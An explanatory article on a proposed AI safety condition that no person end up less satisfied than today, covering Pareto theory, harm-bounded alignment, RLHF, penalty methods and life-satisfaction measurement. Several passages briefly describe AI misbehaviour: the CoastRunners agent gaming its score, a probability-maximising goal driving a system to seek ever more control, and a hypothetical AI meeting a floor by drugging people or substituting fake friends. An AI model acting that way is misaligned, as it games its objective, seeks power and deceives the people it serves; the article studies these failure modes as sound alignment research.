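# "Everyone at least as satisfied as today" as a lower bound for AI: how the criterion works and where it fails

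## What the criterion says and why it was proposed

"Everyone at least as satisfied as today" is a proposed safety condition for powerful artificial intelligence (AI). It requires that, whatever else an AI system pursues, no person ends up less satisfied than they are now. The condition is modest by the standards of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. It sets a lower bound on acceptable futures without describing a good one. Proponents hope that a lower bound is easier to write down and agree on than an ideal.

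### The formula and its parts

In symbols, the AI should choose an outcome x so as to

maximise V(x) subject to s_i(x) ≥ s_i(b) for every i in N.

Here x ranges over the outcomes that the AI's available actions can bring about. V is the AI's objective, such as economic growth, cures for diseases, or the wishes of the company that runs it. N is the group of people the condition protects, and i is any one of them. The baseline, b, is the state of affairs used for comparison, which in the plain version is the world today. s_i measures person i's satisfaction in any state of affairs. Person i's satisfaction at the baseline, s_i(b), is their floor, the lowest level the criterion allows them. Floors differ from person to person because people start at different levels of satisfaction.

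Suppose the world has three people. Today Ana's satisfaction is 8 out of 10, Ben's is 5 and Chi's is 2. An AI can either develop a cheap treatment for an illness that Chi has badly and Ben has mildly, or transfer some of Ana's land to Ben and Chi.

| | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 | baseline |
| Treatment | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | passes |
| Transfer | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 | fails |

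The transfer adds twice as many points as the treatment but still fails, because Ana drops from 8 to 7. If V is the total, an AI without the floor picks the transfer and an AI with the floor picks the treatment, so the total ends up three points lower with the floor. The size of the gains to others makes no difference. A transfer that raised Chi to 10 and lowered Ana to 7.9 would also fail.

### Satisfaction, preference and Pareto

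The numbers in the table could represent how content people feel (felt satisfaction), how satisfied they say they are when asked (reported satisfaction), or how closely the world matches what they want, whether or not they know it (preference fulfilment). One of these can change without the others. If Chi's estranged brother recovers from an illness and Chi never hears of it, Chi's preference for his recovery is fulfilled, but Chi's mood and survey answers don't change.

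Someone who prefers x to y ranks x above y. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, economists usually infer "revealed preferences" from what people choose, then represent them with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher ones. Such a function provably exists for anyone whose rankings obey certain consistency axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that real people's rankings do, partly because people hold values that they cannot trade off on a single scale. That doubt matters even for a requirement as weak as a floor. Suppose an AI could make Ben much richer in a way that empties the village he grew up in. Ben may be unable to say whether this life is better than his present one, worse, or exactly as good. In that case, there is no answer to whether "s_i(x) ≥ s_i(b)" holds for Ben.

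A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A situation is Pareto-optimal when no such change is possible. The criterion keeps only the requirement that nobody be worse off, so a world identical to today's passes it.

A move to a Pareto-optimal world is not always a Pareto improvement. Suppose that today's world, the treatment and the transfer are the only options. Today's world is not Pareto-optimal, since the treatment helps Ben and Chi without making anyone worse off. The world after the transfer is Pareto-optimal, because either alternative would be worse for Ben and for Chi. But moving from today's world to the transfer is not a Pareto improvement, because it makes someone else worse off. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock warn against confusing the two ideas in *Majority Rule,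 Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The floor compares each outcome with today's world, so it rules out many excellent outcomes in which someone would be worse off than today.

### A constraint on a goal, or the goal itself

In the formula, the floor is a constraint that only rules out options, and V determines which of the remaining options the AI chooses. A designer could instead drop V and make the floor the whole goal, so that the AI aims only to keep everyone at or above today's level. Goals limited to meeting a minimum in this way lead to odd behavior, even though this design sounds more cautious.

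For one thing, the AI would then have no reason to develop the treatment, since doing nothing meets every floor just as well. Uncertainty creates a more serious problem. An AI that maximises the probability that everyone meets their floor always has more to do, because a little more control over events always makes that outcome a little more likely. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, raises this problem for probability-maximising goals in general. *A list of core AI safety problems* (Davidad, 2023) proposes capping the target at a reasonable probability, such as 98%, so that the system gains nothing from further power.

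Goals also permit trades that constraints exclude. If the aim is for as many people as possible to meet their floors, an AI may push Ana below hers to keep Ben and Chi above theirs. The same contrast appears in Robert Nozick's account of rights as "side-constraints" on the pursuit of other ends, which Gabriel (2020) draws on in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Gabriel was not confident that anyone could build such constraints into AI, partly because systems that learn by maximising a reward fit most naturally with moral theories that also maximise something. The most promising technique he found, constrained optimisation, required designers to specify the constraints completely in advance, and even then the trained systems tended to respect them only approximately.

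### Why settle for a minimum

Attempts to write down everything people care about have a poor record. Gabriel explains that designers give an AI some proxy for what they want, and that fully optimising even a proxy that is almost right can be disastrous. His small-scale example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which an AI trained to maximise its score circled indefinitely, collecting points and never finishing the race. There is also no settled account of what the proxy should stand for. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that the phrase "value alignment" itself still has no agreed meaning.

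Gabriel distinguishes a maximalist conception of alignment, which seeks the correct or best scheme of human values, from a minimalist one, which ties AI to some plausible scheme and focuses on avoiding unsafe outcomes. The satisfaction floor is minimalist, and so is davidad's programme, in which designers specify the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, and leave the rest of human values for later. *Safety First*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the hypothesis behind this programme, which davidad calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that preventing actively harmful outcomes is enough for safety and should be easier than full alignment. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* states the aim relative to the present, saying that the AI should help to end the period of acute danger without creating catastrophic risks "worse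 than the status quo".

Some of this reasoning carries over to a satisfaction floor, but less than one might expect. Davidad concedes that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify and will take a great deal of work. A floor for every person is much harder, because checking it requires judging how each of more than eight billion people is doing, which checking humanity's survival does not. The task is still lighter than full alignment because each judgment is a yes or a no. The AI only has to determine whether Chi is at least as well off as today, not how much better the treatment is for Chi or what Chi's ideal life would look like.

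The other hope is that people can agree on the criterion, since those who disagree about the ideal society can often agree on what they want to be spared. Karl Popper's political philosophy rests on a similar thought. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 essay in *Partisan Review*, summarises it as the view that reformers should turn their energy against "the greatest and most visible evils" and give up planning the whole of society around a supposed final good. Buchanan and Tullock make a comparable claim in *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, describing the ethical assumptions behind Pareto's rule as very weak ones "which should command wide assent".

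People who accept this rule may not accept it as a constraint on an AI. Economists who follow Pareto's rule approve of changes that harm nobody, but Buchanan and Tullock point out that they are "simply silent" about all other changes, so they don't judge the transfer at all. An AI bound by the floor, however, must refuse it. Almost anyone can accept that the treatment is a good thing, but Chi, at 2, may well disagree that every project that would lower Ana's score of 8 by a point should be blocked.

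The third attraction is technical. The floor doesn't require comparisons between people, because it compares Ana tomorrow with Ana today and never with Chi. Suppose that Ana's feelings run ten times as deep as the others', so that each of her points should count as ten. Today's total becomes 80 + 5 + 2 = 87 and the transfer's becomes 70 + 8 + 6 = 84, so the transfer now lowers the total instead of raising it. The floor still rejects the transfer, because it still leaves Ana less satisfied than she is today. More generally, each person's scale can be changed separately without affecting which outcomes pass, as long as the order of that person's levels stays the same.

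This holds only for the constraint. When several outcomes pass, the choice among them depends on V, and if V is a sum of satisfaction, that choice again requires comparing satisfaction between people. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar point about the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal options. A system that has narrowed its choice to the frontier can select a single policy only through an implicit weighting of values, an arbitrary tie-break or a referral to human judgment. The floor reduces the range of outcomes over which people's interests have to be weighed against each other, but it does not determine how to weigh them within that range.

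### The unanimity tradition

Under Pareto's rule, a change counts as an improvement only if nobody would object to it on their own account. The equivalent voting procedure is unanimity, which political economists associate with the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. In their work on voting, Brennan and Lomasky quote Buchanan as calling the rule of unanimity "the Wicksellian equivalent of a Pareto move".

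Buchanan and Tullock argue for unanimity by considering a person who is choosing a constitution without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. Under majority rule, the winners can harm the losers without compensating them, much as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours. Only requiring unanimous consent reduces the expected harm to zero. So if reaching decisions took no time or effort, a rational person would always choose unanimity.

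Side payments keep the rule from blocking every change. In the factory case, the residents could pay a tax that subsidises smoke-abatement equipment. If they would pay more to be rid of the smoke than the equipment costs, some version of that deal suits everyone. Similarly, the transfer of Ana's land meets the criterion if Ben and Chi can give her something in return that is worth at least a point to her and still come out ahead.

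But reaching agreement takes time and effort, and for Buchanan and Tullock this is the only good reason to accept anything less than unanimity. According to a review of their book at Econlib, the closer a rule comes to requiring everyone's vote, the more tempted each voter is to hold out for a bribe. The political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) went further. He traced the ideal of government by consent from John Locke onwards and concluded that it is logically unattainable, because people remain vulnerable to the authority of others however political decisions are made.

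The floor's closest formal precedent is the game-theory condition of "individual rationality". As Buchanan and Tullock use it, the condition holds when no player finishes a game with less than they had before it. Their road-repair example shows that whether it holds can depend on the baseline. Three people divide one unit of money by majority vote, and two of them take half each, leaving the third with nothing. If the money was a grant from outside, everyone started at zero and the condition holds. If it came from taxes on the three, each started with a third, and the condition fails because the excluded player lost that share.

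A satisfaction floor for AI differs from this tradition in that nobody votes. The AI estimates s_i for each person and acts on the estimate. This removes the hold-out problem, because Ana has no vote to sell, but it also removes the check on mistakes. Buchanan and Tullock assume that only the individual can measure their own satisfaction, and they treat everybody's actual agreement as the evidence that a proposal harms nobody. An AI that wrongly estimated Ana's satisfaction at 8 after the transfer would go ahead while she protested.

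### Relatives in AI research

Several AI researchers have proposed similar conditions. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) recommends aiming for "Pareto-preferred futures", which more or less everyone would strongly prefer. Davidad holds that proposals for decisive uses of AI should come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements" for all citizens. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested, as a lower bound on the future, a world in which an AI builds a private utopia for each person.

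Other researchers work on the systems that companies train now. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study reward models, the components that score an AI's answers during training. Earlier work had shown that a standard reward model can score an answer higher than an alternative that is both more helpful and less toxic. To prevent this, they treat principles such as helpfulness and non-toxicity as voters and look for ways to guarantee Pareto optimality.

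The nearest match to the formula is "harm-bounded alignment". In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, subject to a separate floor for each person. But they measure welfare relative to a model that chooses between two options at random, so a person can meet a floor of zero and still be worse off than before anyone used the model.

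## How a satisfaction floor is built into an AI system's objective

Most chatbots learn what to aim for through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training steers the chatbot towards answers that score highly. All the comparisons go into one pool, so the process doesn't track whether a particular person does badly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with film reviews in which the majority of raters cared about positive sentiment and a minority cared about brevity. After ordinary RLHF, the language model wrote very positive text and ignored brevity completely. A designer who wants a floor for every person has to know each person's preferences separately.

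### From preferences to welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues designed harm-bounded alignment for an AI that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two replies to a user. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is linear, meaning it is the sum of the features, each multiplied by how much that person cares about it. Utility here means preference fulfilment, which they infer from people's choices.

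Suppose replies differ only in detail and warmth. Ana values a unit of detail at 2 points and a unit of warmth at 1. Chi values detail at −1 and warmth at 2. One question gets two replies, and the first has three more units of detail than the second and one fewer unit of warmth. Ana is then 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 points better off with the first reply, and Chi is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5 points worse off.

The impact vector then summarises the AI's behavior in a single list of numbers. Each question contributes the difference in features between its two replies, multiplied by (p − 0.5), where p is the AI's probability of giving the first reply. The impact vector is the average of these contributions over all the questions the AI will face. If this is the only question and the AI gives the first reply 90% of the time, the impact vector is 0.4 × (3, −1) = (1.2, −0.4). Ana's welfare is 2×1.2 − 0.4 = 2, and Chi's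 is −1.2 − 0.8 = −2. Because of the subtracted half, an AI that chooses at random gives everyone a welfare of zero.

The impact vector makes floors easy to handle. A model's internal parameters affect welfare in complicated, nonlinear ways, but welfare is linear in the impact vector. Any blend of two achievable impact vectors is also achievable, because a model can give different replies with different probabilities. The design problem becomes

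maximise Σ w_n (θ_n · ψ) subject to θ_n · ψ ≥ b_n for every person n.

Here ψ is the impact vector, θ_n lists how much person n cares about each feature, w_n is the weight the designer gives that person, and b_n is their floor. Each floor adds a linear inequality that rules out some achievable impacts. The result is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

If there were only one kind of question, setting a floor of zero for both Ana and Chi would force the AI to toss a coin, since whatever one gains the other loses. With several kinds of question, both can gain, because the AI can side with Ana on those she cares about more and with Chi on those Chi cares about more.

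### What a binding floor does

The effect of a floor is easiest to see with two policies, measured by how much each person's satisfaction changes from today.

| | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | +4 | +2 | −1 | 5 |
| Policy B | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Half A, half B | +2 | +1 | 0 | 3 |

An AI that only maximises the total picks A. Adding a floor of zero for everyone means that no one may end up less satisfied than today. If the AI follows A for a share p of its decisions and B for the rest, Chi's change is −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p, which stays at or above zero only if p is at most one half. The total is 1 + 4p, which rises with p, so the AI follows each policy for half of its decisions. The floor therefore lowers the total from 5 to 3.

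A person's floor binds when they would fall below it without its protection. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best outcome under floors also maximises an ordinary weighted sum of welfare, in which person n's weight is w_n + η_n instead of w_n. The extra weight η_n is zero for anyone whose floor doesn't bind. In the example, only Chi's floor binds. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and Chi's extra weight is 2, which gives her a total of 3. Policy A then scores 4 + 2 − 3 = 3 and policy B also scores 3, so the AI can't raise the weighted sum by moving away from the mixture.

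The extra weight is also the rate at which raising the floor lowers the achievable total. Raising Chi's floor by 0.1 lowers that total by 0.2. As a floor rises, each further increase of the same size lowers the total by at least as much as the one before.

But a designer can't replace the floor with the extra weight alone, because the inequality is still needed to select the right mixture. At a weight of exactly 3, A, B and every mixture of them score the same, so the weight doesn't single out the half-and-half mixture. At 2.9 the AI picks A and Chi loses a point, and at 3.1 it picks B and the total falls to 1.

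The mixture also protects Chi only on average. Chi's gains and losses roughly cancel out if the AI makes thousands of small decisions, but if it makes one large decision by tossing a coin, Chi has an even chance of ending up worse off than today. A designer who wants the floor to hold however the coin lands has to rule out the mixture. That leaves B and doing nothing, and B is the better of the two.

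### Four choices of floor

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest four levels for b_n. The first is zero, the level of a model that chooses at random. The second is what each person would get from a random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery and does what that person wants. The third lets people lose a small fraction of the most they could gain. The fourth is the max-min value, the highest level that everyone can reach at once.

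Here is what each choice does to policies A and B if today's world, rather than a random model, is the zero point.

| Floor | Share of A | Chi's change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −1 | 5 |
| Random dictatorship | 67% | −0.33 | 3.67 |
| Lose at most 5% of best possible gain | 52.5% | −0.05 | 3.1 |
| No change from today | 50% | 0 | 3 |
| Max-min value | 25% | +0.5 | 2 |

Under the random-dictatorship floor, Chi still ends up less satisfied than today. Ana and Ben would both choose A, so the lottery picks A two times out of three, and the floor guarantees Chi only the low satisfaction expected from that lottery.

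The max-min floor is stricter than the satisfaction criterion because it requires the AI to raise the smallest gain as far as possible. It is close to the method Chakraborty and colleagues proposed for their film-review problem. They sort raters into groups with similar preferences, train a separate reward model for each group, and then train the chatbot to maximise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. This protects groups and not individuals, and it works less well for small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that a minority needs to supply about 20% of the data before the method brings it roughly level with the majority.

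The satisfaction level under a random model can be far from today's. Suppose a housing office currently gives Ana the option she prefers 90% of the time, and getting her way is worth 10 points to her. Measured against a coin toss, she has (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 points today. An AI that sides with her only 60% of the time gives her 1 point, which is above a floor of zero but 3 points below what she has today. Conversely, if the office currently sides with Chi only 20% of the time, a floor of zero requires the AI to make Chi much better off than today.

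The same mathematics can use today's world as the baseline. In an appendix, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a constraint based on "public spirit", which compares each outcome with a reference point such as the status quo. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how willing people are to accept a personal loss for a social gain. At γ = 0 they accept no loss, and the constraint becomes the satisfaction criterion. With equal weights, Chi would accept policy A outright once γ reached 3/8, because A raises average satisfaction by 5/3 and lowers Chi's by 1. To use this version, a designer has to describe the status quo as a way of answering the same questions the AI will answer. This is feasible for a housing office that already makes the same decisions, but much harder for an AI that does things nobody does today.

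### A test on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the design on Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries made over 200,000 pairwise judgments of chatbot replies. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had given at least 20 responses, described the replies by 15 features, and estimated from each annotator's choices how much that person cared about each feature. They calculated each annotator's welfare under several rules for combining these preferences.

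Three of the rules had no floor: the utilitarian rule, RLHF and random dictatorship. The utilitarian rule maximises total welfare. The researchers prove that RLHF has the same effect on welfare as drawing a random annotator for each question and answering as that person would. Under all three rules, welfare varied widely and some annotators ended up below zero, meaning they would have done better with a model that chose at random. The people harmed are those whose preferences conflict with the direction the model takes. When the researchers assumed that people choose more consistently, the gap between the best-off and the worst-off widened under all three rules.

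With a floor, nobody fell below the chosen level. As the floor rose towards zero, average welfare dropped and more annotators ended up exactly at their floor. Most of the drop came from a small number of people whose floors were binding. Removing one of them from the data also removed that person's floor, and everyone else gained. Protecting a few people with unusual preferences can therefore greatly reduce average welfare, which gives a designer a motive to leave them out of the data.

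The test is better evidence of the trade-offs floors require than of whether they work. The calculation enforces the floors, so it was bound to find nobody below them, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot to see whether it would behave as calculated. They also treated the estimated preferences as the true ones. In a separate check, preferences estimated this way correctly predicted 74.5% of choices not used in the estimation. Each person's 15 numbers were estimated from an average of only 57 comparisons. Some of the wrong predictions may reflect people's own inconsistency, but some annotators who meet their floor in the calculation probably fall below it in reality. The guarantee also covers only the listed features.

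Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under random dictatorship, but the method lost 26.0% of the best achievable total on this dataset. With a satisfaction floor, anyone whose floor binds has a reason to exaggerate their losses. If Chi claims to lose 3 points under policy A instead of 1, the AI can follow A only a quarter of the time to keep Chi's reported change at zero. Chi's true change is then +0.5 instead of 0, while Ana's gain falls from 2 points to 1.

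### Penalties for making people worse off

An older approach discourages harm without ruling it out. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, studied an AI agent that completes a task in a place that others will use afterwards. The agent has estimates of V(s), how well someone can expect to do if they start from situation s. Suppose it starts in situation s_0 and finishes in s′. Leaving aside discounting of the future, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

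α × Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s_0)).

P(V) is the probability that the agent assigns to each estimate, and the "caring coefficient" α sets how much other people count. The important part is the minimum. If someone could expect 5 at the start, leaving them with 3 counts as 3, but leaving them with 9 counts only as 5. The agent loses reward for making people worse off than they were at the start and gains nothing for making them better off. (Other research on side effects uses different baselines.)

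In one of the researchers' simulated environments, agents wanted to play with a doll, and the first agent could choose where to leave it. When its reward depended on the others' average prospects, it moved the doll closer to most of them. When its reward included the minimum, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one of them. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), by the same researchers, presents the formula as a way to "penalize negative change". Its example is a robot chef in a shared student kitchen that shouldn't finish all the milk.

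An AI that is penalized for harming people can still harm them if it gains enough by doing so. Suppose its ordinary reward is the total from the first table, and it loses c points for every point that anyone loses relative to today. Policy A scores 5 − c and policy B scores 1. The AI picks A whenever c is below 4, even though Chi loses a point, and picks B whenever c is above 4. A half-and-half mixture scores the average of the two, so it never beats the better one. No value of c makes the AI prefer the mixture that a floor would select.

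Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the best strategy may include doing harm and then just enough good to make up for it. This is a particular danger when a single V describes several people at once. If one V covers Ben and Chi together, policy A looks like a gain of 1, and Chi's loss is hidden. The penalty also requires comparing people, because it adds up losses that may be on very different scales. A hard floor avoids that comparison. Because the penalty applies only when the agent finishes, an agent that has harmed people may also do better by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step reduces the agent's total reward, future rewards count as much as present ones, and some strategy is certain to finish.

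Penalties are common in machine learning because they are simple to add to ordinary training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using them for requirements that are meant to be non-negotiable. In convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, a penalty of exactly the right size can recover the constrained solution, although it may leave ties like the one between A and B. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem, and then there may be no penalty that works. In their example, the goal is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. The right answer is the x at which sin x equals the limit. No penalty makes this the best solution, because a penalty below 1 gives x = π/2 regardless of the limit, and a penalty above 1 gives x = 0.

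Finding a good penalty by trial and error also takes more computation. When the target was a neural network with half its connections removed, a search over penalties took seven full training runs, while a method that handled the constraint directly needed one. Ramirez and colleagues also worry about accountability, because a designer who lowers a penalty can call it routine tuning, even if the resulting chatbot gives a few unsafe answers in exchange for being slightly more helpful. Lowering a stated floor is a visible change that others can check and contest.

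One alternative they discuss adjusts a penalty during training, raising it while the system violates the constraint and lowering it once there is room to spare. Applied to a satisfaction floor, this would amount to searching for each person's η_n. It doesn't fully guarantee the floor either, since a system that respects a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data.

### What people's choices can reveal

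Everything so far assumes that the designer knows how much each person gains or loses, but developers usually have only pairwise comparisons, which show what someone prefers and not how strongly. Researchers commonly estimate the strength of a preference with the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose the better option more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. Someone who picks X over Y nine times out of ten presumably cares more than someone who picks it six times out of ten. A parameter β controls how closely choices follow utility. When β is very high, people always pick the option they prefer, so their choices don't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

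Pooling such choices can lose a lot of welfare. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by "distortion", the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a training method achieves. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2 when β is large. So at β = 10, even the best method may deliver only a fifth of the achievable welfare. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does.

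These are worst cases, and distortion may be lower with real preferences. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that gives different answers to different groups of users and extends the best possible guarantee to every group at once. They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training and the actual ratings to measure welfare. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that treated everyone alike. Serving the coffees at random also did better than that method, at 1.12. The simulated comparisons always favored the coffee the person had rated higher, a case the theory's guarantees don't cover.

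A policy can have low distortion and still leave some people below their floor. Distortion measures a group's average satisfaction relative to the best available outcome, so a low value can hide large losses for individuals and doesn't show how the outcome compares with today's world. If Chi prefers B to A, both could be better than today or both could be worse. To learn whether a policy meets Chi's floor, a designer has to offer today's world as one of the options.

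If today's world is one of the options, comparisons can be enough for some purposes. Chi's honest choice between policy A and today's world shows whether A on its own meets Chi's floor, regardless of how strongly Chi prefers one to the other. But the strength of Chi's preferences matters when the AI mixes policies. The half-and-half mixture works only because Chi's loss under A is no larger than Chi's gain under B. If the loss were three times the gain, the AI could follow A at most a quarter of the time, yet Chi would rank A, B and today's world in the same order. A designer can therefore learn from comparisons which policies are safe on their own, but not how far to mix a harmful policy with a helpful one, and in the example the mixture produced most of the benefit.

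In theory, asking a person the same question repeatedly would reveal how strongly they feel. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove that a small number of repetitions is enough to rank AI models by average utility. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models.

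This is less helpful for floors, because random errors cancel out when a designer averages over many people, but Chi's floor depends on Chi alone. If Chi is evenly torn between two options, 25 answers give the probability of choosing the first only to within about 10 percentage points, and halving that error takes 100 answers. The theory also assumes that each answer is independent. If Chi remembers the first answer and repeats it, the other 99 add no information. Developers are far from having this many answers per person. LM Arena, a website where people compare AI models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three votes each.

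Comparisons may not even reveal whether people want a floor. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) point out that priorities such as egalitarianism are global, meaning that what they imply for one decision can depend on what happens in others. Someone who wants nobody to end up worse off overall might accept a decision in which Chi loses a point if Chi gains elsewhere, and reject it if Chi doesn't. If asked about that decision alone, they have no correct answer to give. Flanigan and Si warn that forcing people to choose when they feel conflicted can distort the data, and suggest asking people about their priorities directly.

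## What "satisfied" measures, and the problem of adaptive preferences

Even with unlimited answers from every person, a designer would still have to decide what s_i measures. If it measures felt satisfaction, an AI could take away someone's work, home and friends and still meet their floor by giving them a drug that kept up their mood, because the formula counts contentment from a drug the same as contentment from a good life. Felt satisfaction still looks like a natural choice, since people who feel as content as before don't seem to have lost anything that matters to them.

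### Contentment without a good life

Nozick imagined an extreme version of this in *The Experience Machine* (1974). A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They have whatever experiences they chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and believe it is all real. Nozick thought people would refuse to live this way, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be brave or kind, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

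Deception can have the same effect without any machine. In 1989, Nozick described a man who takes pride in his art and loves his family. The critics who praise him snicker in private, his partner has secret affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. He feels as satisfied as he would if everything were as he believes. An AI that replaced a person's friends with convincing imitations could also meet a floor on felt satisfaction.

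Most people refuse the machine, but their reasons are less clear than Nozick supposed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports refusal rates of 84% in one study and 71% in another. When a third study asked people to imagine they were already in the machine, only 13% chose to leave. Replacing the machine with a pill raised the share who chose pleasure from 29% to 53%, although a pill changes only how people feel, not their view of the world. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that status quo bias (an irrational preference for how things already are) and risk aversion may explain the refusals better than any value people place on reality.

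These results weaken the experience machine as an argument about what makes a life go well, but they do much less to defend a floor on felt satisfaction. Part of the criterion's appeal is that nearly everyone could agree to it. Most people don't want to leave their current lives for the tank, so whatever their reasons, they are unlikely to agree to a condition that lets an AI put them there. It is also odd to dismiss a preference for the way things are as a bias when the criterion takes today's world as its reference point.

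### Reports on a scale that moves

Reported satisfaction is easier to collect, because researchers can ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. But the steps on that scale have no fixed size. One widely used question defines 10 as "the best possible life for you" and 0 as the worst, so people give the same feeling a different number when their idea of the best possible life changes. Economists call this rescaling.

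Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe it with a formula:

reported satisfaction = (felt satisfaction − k) / d.

Here k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved since the first survey, and d is how much the scale has stretched. At the start, k is 0 and d is 1. Suppose Ana feels and reports 8. A war then lowers her felt satisfaction to 6.4, but it also lowers the best life she can imagine from 10 to 8, which makes d equal to 0.8. She reports 6.4 / 0.8 = 8, so she still meets her floor. Suppose instead that there is no war, and an AI's discoveries raise her felt satisfaction to 9 and the best life she can imagine to 12. She reports 9 / 1.2 = 7.5 and falls below her floor, even though she feels more satisfied.

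Something like the first case seems to have happened in Ukraine. In Gallup surveys, average reported satisfaction was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But the 2023 survey also asked people to rate how their lives had been five years earlier, and these ratings were far higher than the ones people gave in 2018. After correcting for this, Prati and Senik estimate that satisfaction fell by almost two steps on the 2018 scale. A floor on the reported average would not have detected this fall. The surveys don't show how any particular Ukrainian's satisfaction changed, since they interviewed different people, and the second covered only those still living in the country.

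In the raw answers, 2020 looks like one of the happiest years on record in France, but after correction by the same method it looks like a bad one. In the United States, reported satisfaction showed no clear trend between 1959 and 2008, while the corrected figure at least doubled.

A rival explanation for flat answers is the "hedonic treadmill" theory, in which people's feelings themselves drift back as they get used to new circumstances. Prati and Senik acknowledge that this theory and rescaling predict the same survey answers, and that both processes may be at work. If the treadmill explains the Ukrainian figures, people there did feel about as content as before, and the invasion would not have breached a floor on felt satisfaction either.

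Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, tested for rescaling without relying on memory. If the scale has stretched, the same event should move people's answers by fewer points than it used to. Harrison measured how answers changed after unemployment, separation, a partner's death, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. The data were about 650,000 observations from a German survey that followed the same people between 1991 and 2022. The average effect shrank by about 35%, and the effect of unemployment fell from roughly −0.6 points to −0.3. If stretching explains the whole decline, an average answer of about 7.4 in recent years corresponds to roughly 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. But the effects of separation and bereavement didn't clearly shrink, and Harrison can't rule out that some events hurt less, or please less, than they once did.

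There is also evidence against large changes in how people use the scale. *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a study in which people chose the graph that best matched how their own satisfaction had changed over time. Their choices matched the pattern of past survey answers very closely. Stable scales and good memories would explain this, whereas changing scales would explain it only if people also misremembered their past satisfaction in a way that happened to produce the same match. Another post, *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, describes a further test. If the scale has stretched, reported satisfaction should now predict people's big life decisions less well than it used to.

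A floor requires weaker assumptions about these surveys than a history of national happiness does. *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) uses long interviews to challenge the standard assumptions that people space the steps evenly and that different people's answers are comparable. The floor depends on neither, but it does require each person's later answer to be comparable with their own earlier one. Collecting both ratings on the same day makes them comparable. If Ana rates her life now and her life at the baseline in one sitting, the same k and d apply to both answers, so the higher number goes with the higher felt satisfaction, and the designer doesn't have to estimate how far the scale has moved.

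The comparison then depends on Ana's memory. Prati and Senik interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, and found that they remembered their earlier satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported. An earlier South African sample showed a gap of about 0.45 points. People whose satisfaction hasn't changed will therefore tend to report a small improvement, which makes the floor slightly too easy to meet.

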